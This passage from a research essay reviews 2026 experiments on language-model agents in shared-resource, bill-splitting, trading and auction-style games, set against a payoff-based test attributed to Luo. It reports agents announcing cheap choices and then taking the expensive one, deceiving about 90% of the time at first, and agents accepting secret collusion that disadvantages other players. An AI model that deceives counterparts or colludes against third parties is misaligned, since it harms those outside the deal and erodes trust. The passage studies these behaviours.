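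In another version, agents could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one agent did this, four times, and only under the selfish goal. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of good will, because sabotage also used up the agent's turn to earn energy. Agents with the selfish goal found ways to get ahead that used fewer resources, such as advising several rivals to attempt the same job, which would force them to split the reward.

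An agent can neglect its own interests even when nobody benefits. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, put 540 agents into groups of four that drew on a shared stock of materials for eight rounds. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro. For a third of them, running out of materials meant removal from the game. These agents started with 50 units and paid 20 per round, so to survive they had to take an average of at least

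(8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75

units per round. They could ask for up to 36, and the system always granted the full amount. The stock also refilled whatever the agents did, so taking more could not hurt anyone. If agents respond to their actual payoffs, they should all have survived easily. Instead, 22% of the Claude agents, 25% of the Llama agents and 32% of the Nova agents ran out.

After the game, Downes and colleagues asked the agents that were still active how much they would take at each of ten levels of use by the others. No agent chose the maximum at all ten levels. In experiments with people, which used a different game, about 30% of participants typically contribute nothing, no matter what the others do.

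Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents were following a familiar story about protecting a shared resource rather than responding to the payoffs. But the agents had read a description of a stock that could run out, and could not be sure that heavy use was harmless. Some restraint was therefore reasonable, but not to the point of starving. The restraint also varied during the game. When their takings had no lasting consequences, the Claude agents took an average of 17.7 more units in the last round than in the middle of the game.

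The experimenters admit that their game contained no real conflict between private and common interests, so it can't show how the agents would behave in one. The game does show that knowing the payoffs isn't enough to predict behavior, because an agent may act on its own understanding of the situation. Luo's model covers uncertain agents but not agents who are sure of something false.

### The same goal with different habits

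Values and payoffs do not fully determine how well agents do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found large differences in outcomes between agents with the same instructions in the same game. Groups of five agents, all instructed to maximize their own outcome, played six games for ten rounds at a time, with 20 repetitions of each combination of game and models. In every round, the agents planned privately, announced in turn what they would do, and then made their real choices.

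The clearest case is a game in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. If they all order cheap meals, each gets a payoff of 3. If one orders an expensive meal instead, that diner gets 6.8 and the other four get 1.8 each. An expensive meal is therefore worth an extra 5 to whoever eats it, but adding to the shared bill lowers every diner's payoff by 1.2. A diner always gains 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 by switching, but if everyone switches, each gets only 2. Switching fails Luo's test, and if the diners are selfish, we should expect them all to switch.

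Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 behaved as predicted. In mixed groups of the two, every agent ordered the expensive meal and earned 2. A lone Llama 4 Maverick agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Among GPT agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. If the majority always ordered the expensive meal, these averages mean Llama ordered the cheap one in about half of its rounds with Claude and a third of its rounds with GPT.

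Shi and colleagues explain this by saying that Llama treated announcements as promises, while Claude and GPT often announced a cheap order and then chose the expensive one. This fits with Llama doing even worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else's announcement. However, when five Llama agents played together, they usually announced the expensive meal but nearly always ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each. Llama may simply have tended to order the cheap meal, which worked well with other Llama agents but badly with other models.

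All the agents knew the rules and saw the results of every round, so unequal knowledge of the payoffs can't explain the gap. Llama still hadn't learned to protect itself after ten rounds. Honest announcements didn't lead to cooperation. Mixed groups of Claude and GPT lied about their orders in about 90% of cases at first, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive meal.

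The gap depended heavily on the game. It was at most 0.45 in a game about contributing to a common fund, and small in most of the others. Honesty also varied by game. Groups of Claude agents never broke their word when everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort any player made, but they did so 62% of the time when somebody had to volunteer to take a loss. We therefore learn little about a model from a label such as "honest" or "deceptive" unless we also know the game.

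Habits from training can outweigh an assigned value. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-14B on examples of cooperative argument from one game and tested it in another. In the second game, 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Half use more sugar and half use more spice, so they have good reason to trade, but each can break a deal after making it. The experimenters gave trained and untrained agents the same instructions to exploit others.

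| Agents with instructions to exploit | Encounters that led to a completed trade | Avoided starvation | Average wealth at death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.6% | 13% | 47.5 |
| Trained to cooperate | 91.5% | 85% | 144.6 |

The agents also scored their own moral outlook from −1 (pure selfishness) to 1 (pure altruism). All of them started at −0.8, and the trained agents moved only to about −0.75. An observer going by either their instructions or this score would have expected them to cheat. A completed trade isn't necessarily fair, but the trained agents gained more from dealing with each other.

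This seems to contradict the repair market, where one sentence in the instructions almost eliminated fraud. A likely explanation is that instructions predict behavior well when they don't have to overcome a strong habit. GPT-5.1 cheated by default and stopped when its instructions called for fairness, while the trained Qwen agents had learned to cooperate so thoroughly that an instruction to exploit had less effect. A marketplace should therefore observe how an agent behaves under different instructions before relying on its assigned values. The experiments for separating caring from self-interest could help.

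Some of these habits may also spread. In the game used for training, adding one trained agent to a team of five raised its cooperation rate from 25% to 62%. When the trained agent could state its vote but not give reasons, the rate was 38%. Most of the improvement therefore came from persuasion, and an agent's values may predict its conduct less well if it has a persuasive teammate.

### How readiness to exploit can lead to cooperation

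Learning agents get their habits partly from the partners they train with. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), by Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, small neural networks learn to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each trained only to maximize its own reward. Half the time they play another learner, and half the time they play a simple program that cooperates with a fixed probability for each outcome of the previous round. They aren't told which kind of partner they have.

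These selfish agents learned to cooperate with one another. When the experimenters removed the simple programs, or told the agents who their partner was, the agents learned to defect instead. The Coin game experiments produced cooperation by changing the rewards, but here the game and the agents' goals stayed the same.

Weis and colleagues traced the cause in three steps:

1. An agent that meets many unknown partners learns to work out how each one plays and to adjust during the game.
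2. This makes it exploitable. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of the adaptable one learned to reward it just enough to keep it cooperating, while taking a larger share for itself.
3. When two of these exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both eventually cooperated.

An agent that already knows its partner's identity needs to adjust less during the game, so the others can't influence it in this way. This explains why extra knowledge made outcomes worse, even though equal knowledge would have prevented opportunism in Luo's model. The results held over ten training runs, but only for small networks in one simple game. They are still a counterexample to the idea that selfish agents who know how to exploit others will do so.

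### Two allies and a third party

We could predict perfectly how two agents will treat each other and still not know how they will treat anyone else. Suppose two people want the same house, and one agrees to stay away from the auction in return for a share of the savings. Both gain, so their values are compatible with respect to the deal, but the seller gets a lower price.

Language-model agents can form alliances like this too. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in four-player games a chance to coordinate privately with one partner. Most of the models tested accepted, even when told that this would be unfair to the others. In the games that followed, the allies worked together against the remaining players and shared the rewards less equally.

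Checking every pair in a group would miss many such cases. Ten agents form only 45 pairs but 1,012 possible alliances of two to nine members, and any alliance might gain at the expense of someone outside it. To find these conflicts, we would have to treat each alliance as a single actor and compare its gains with the effects on everyone else.

Even this might not protect the person selling the house. Suppose the owner would accept $200,000 and two bidders would have pushed the price to $300,000, but a single bidder gets the house for $210,000. The owner is $10,000 better off than if they had not sold, so the sale passes Luo's test. The $90,000 loss appears only if we compare the sale with the auction that would have taken place without the deal.
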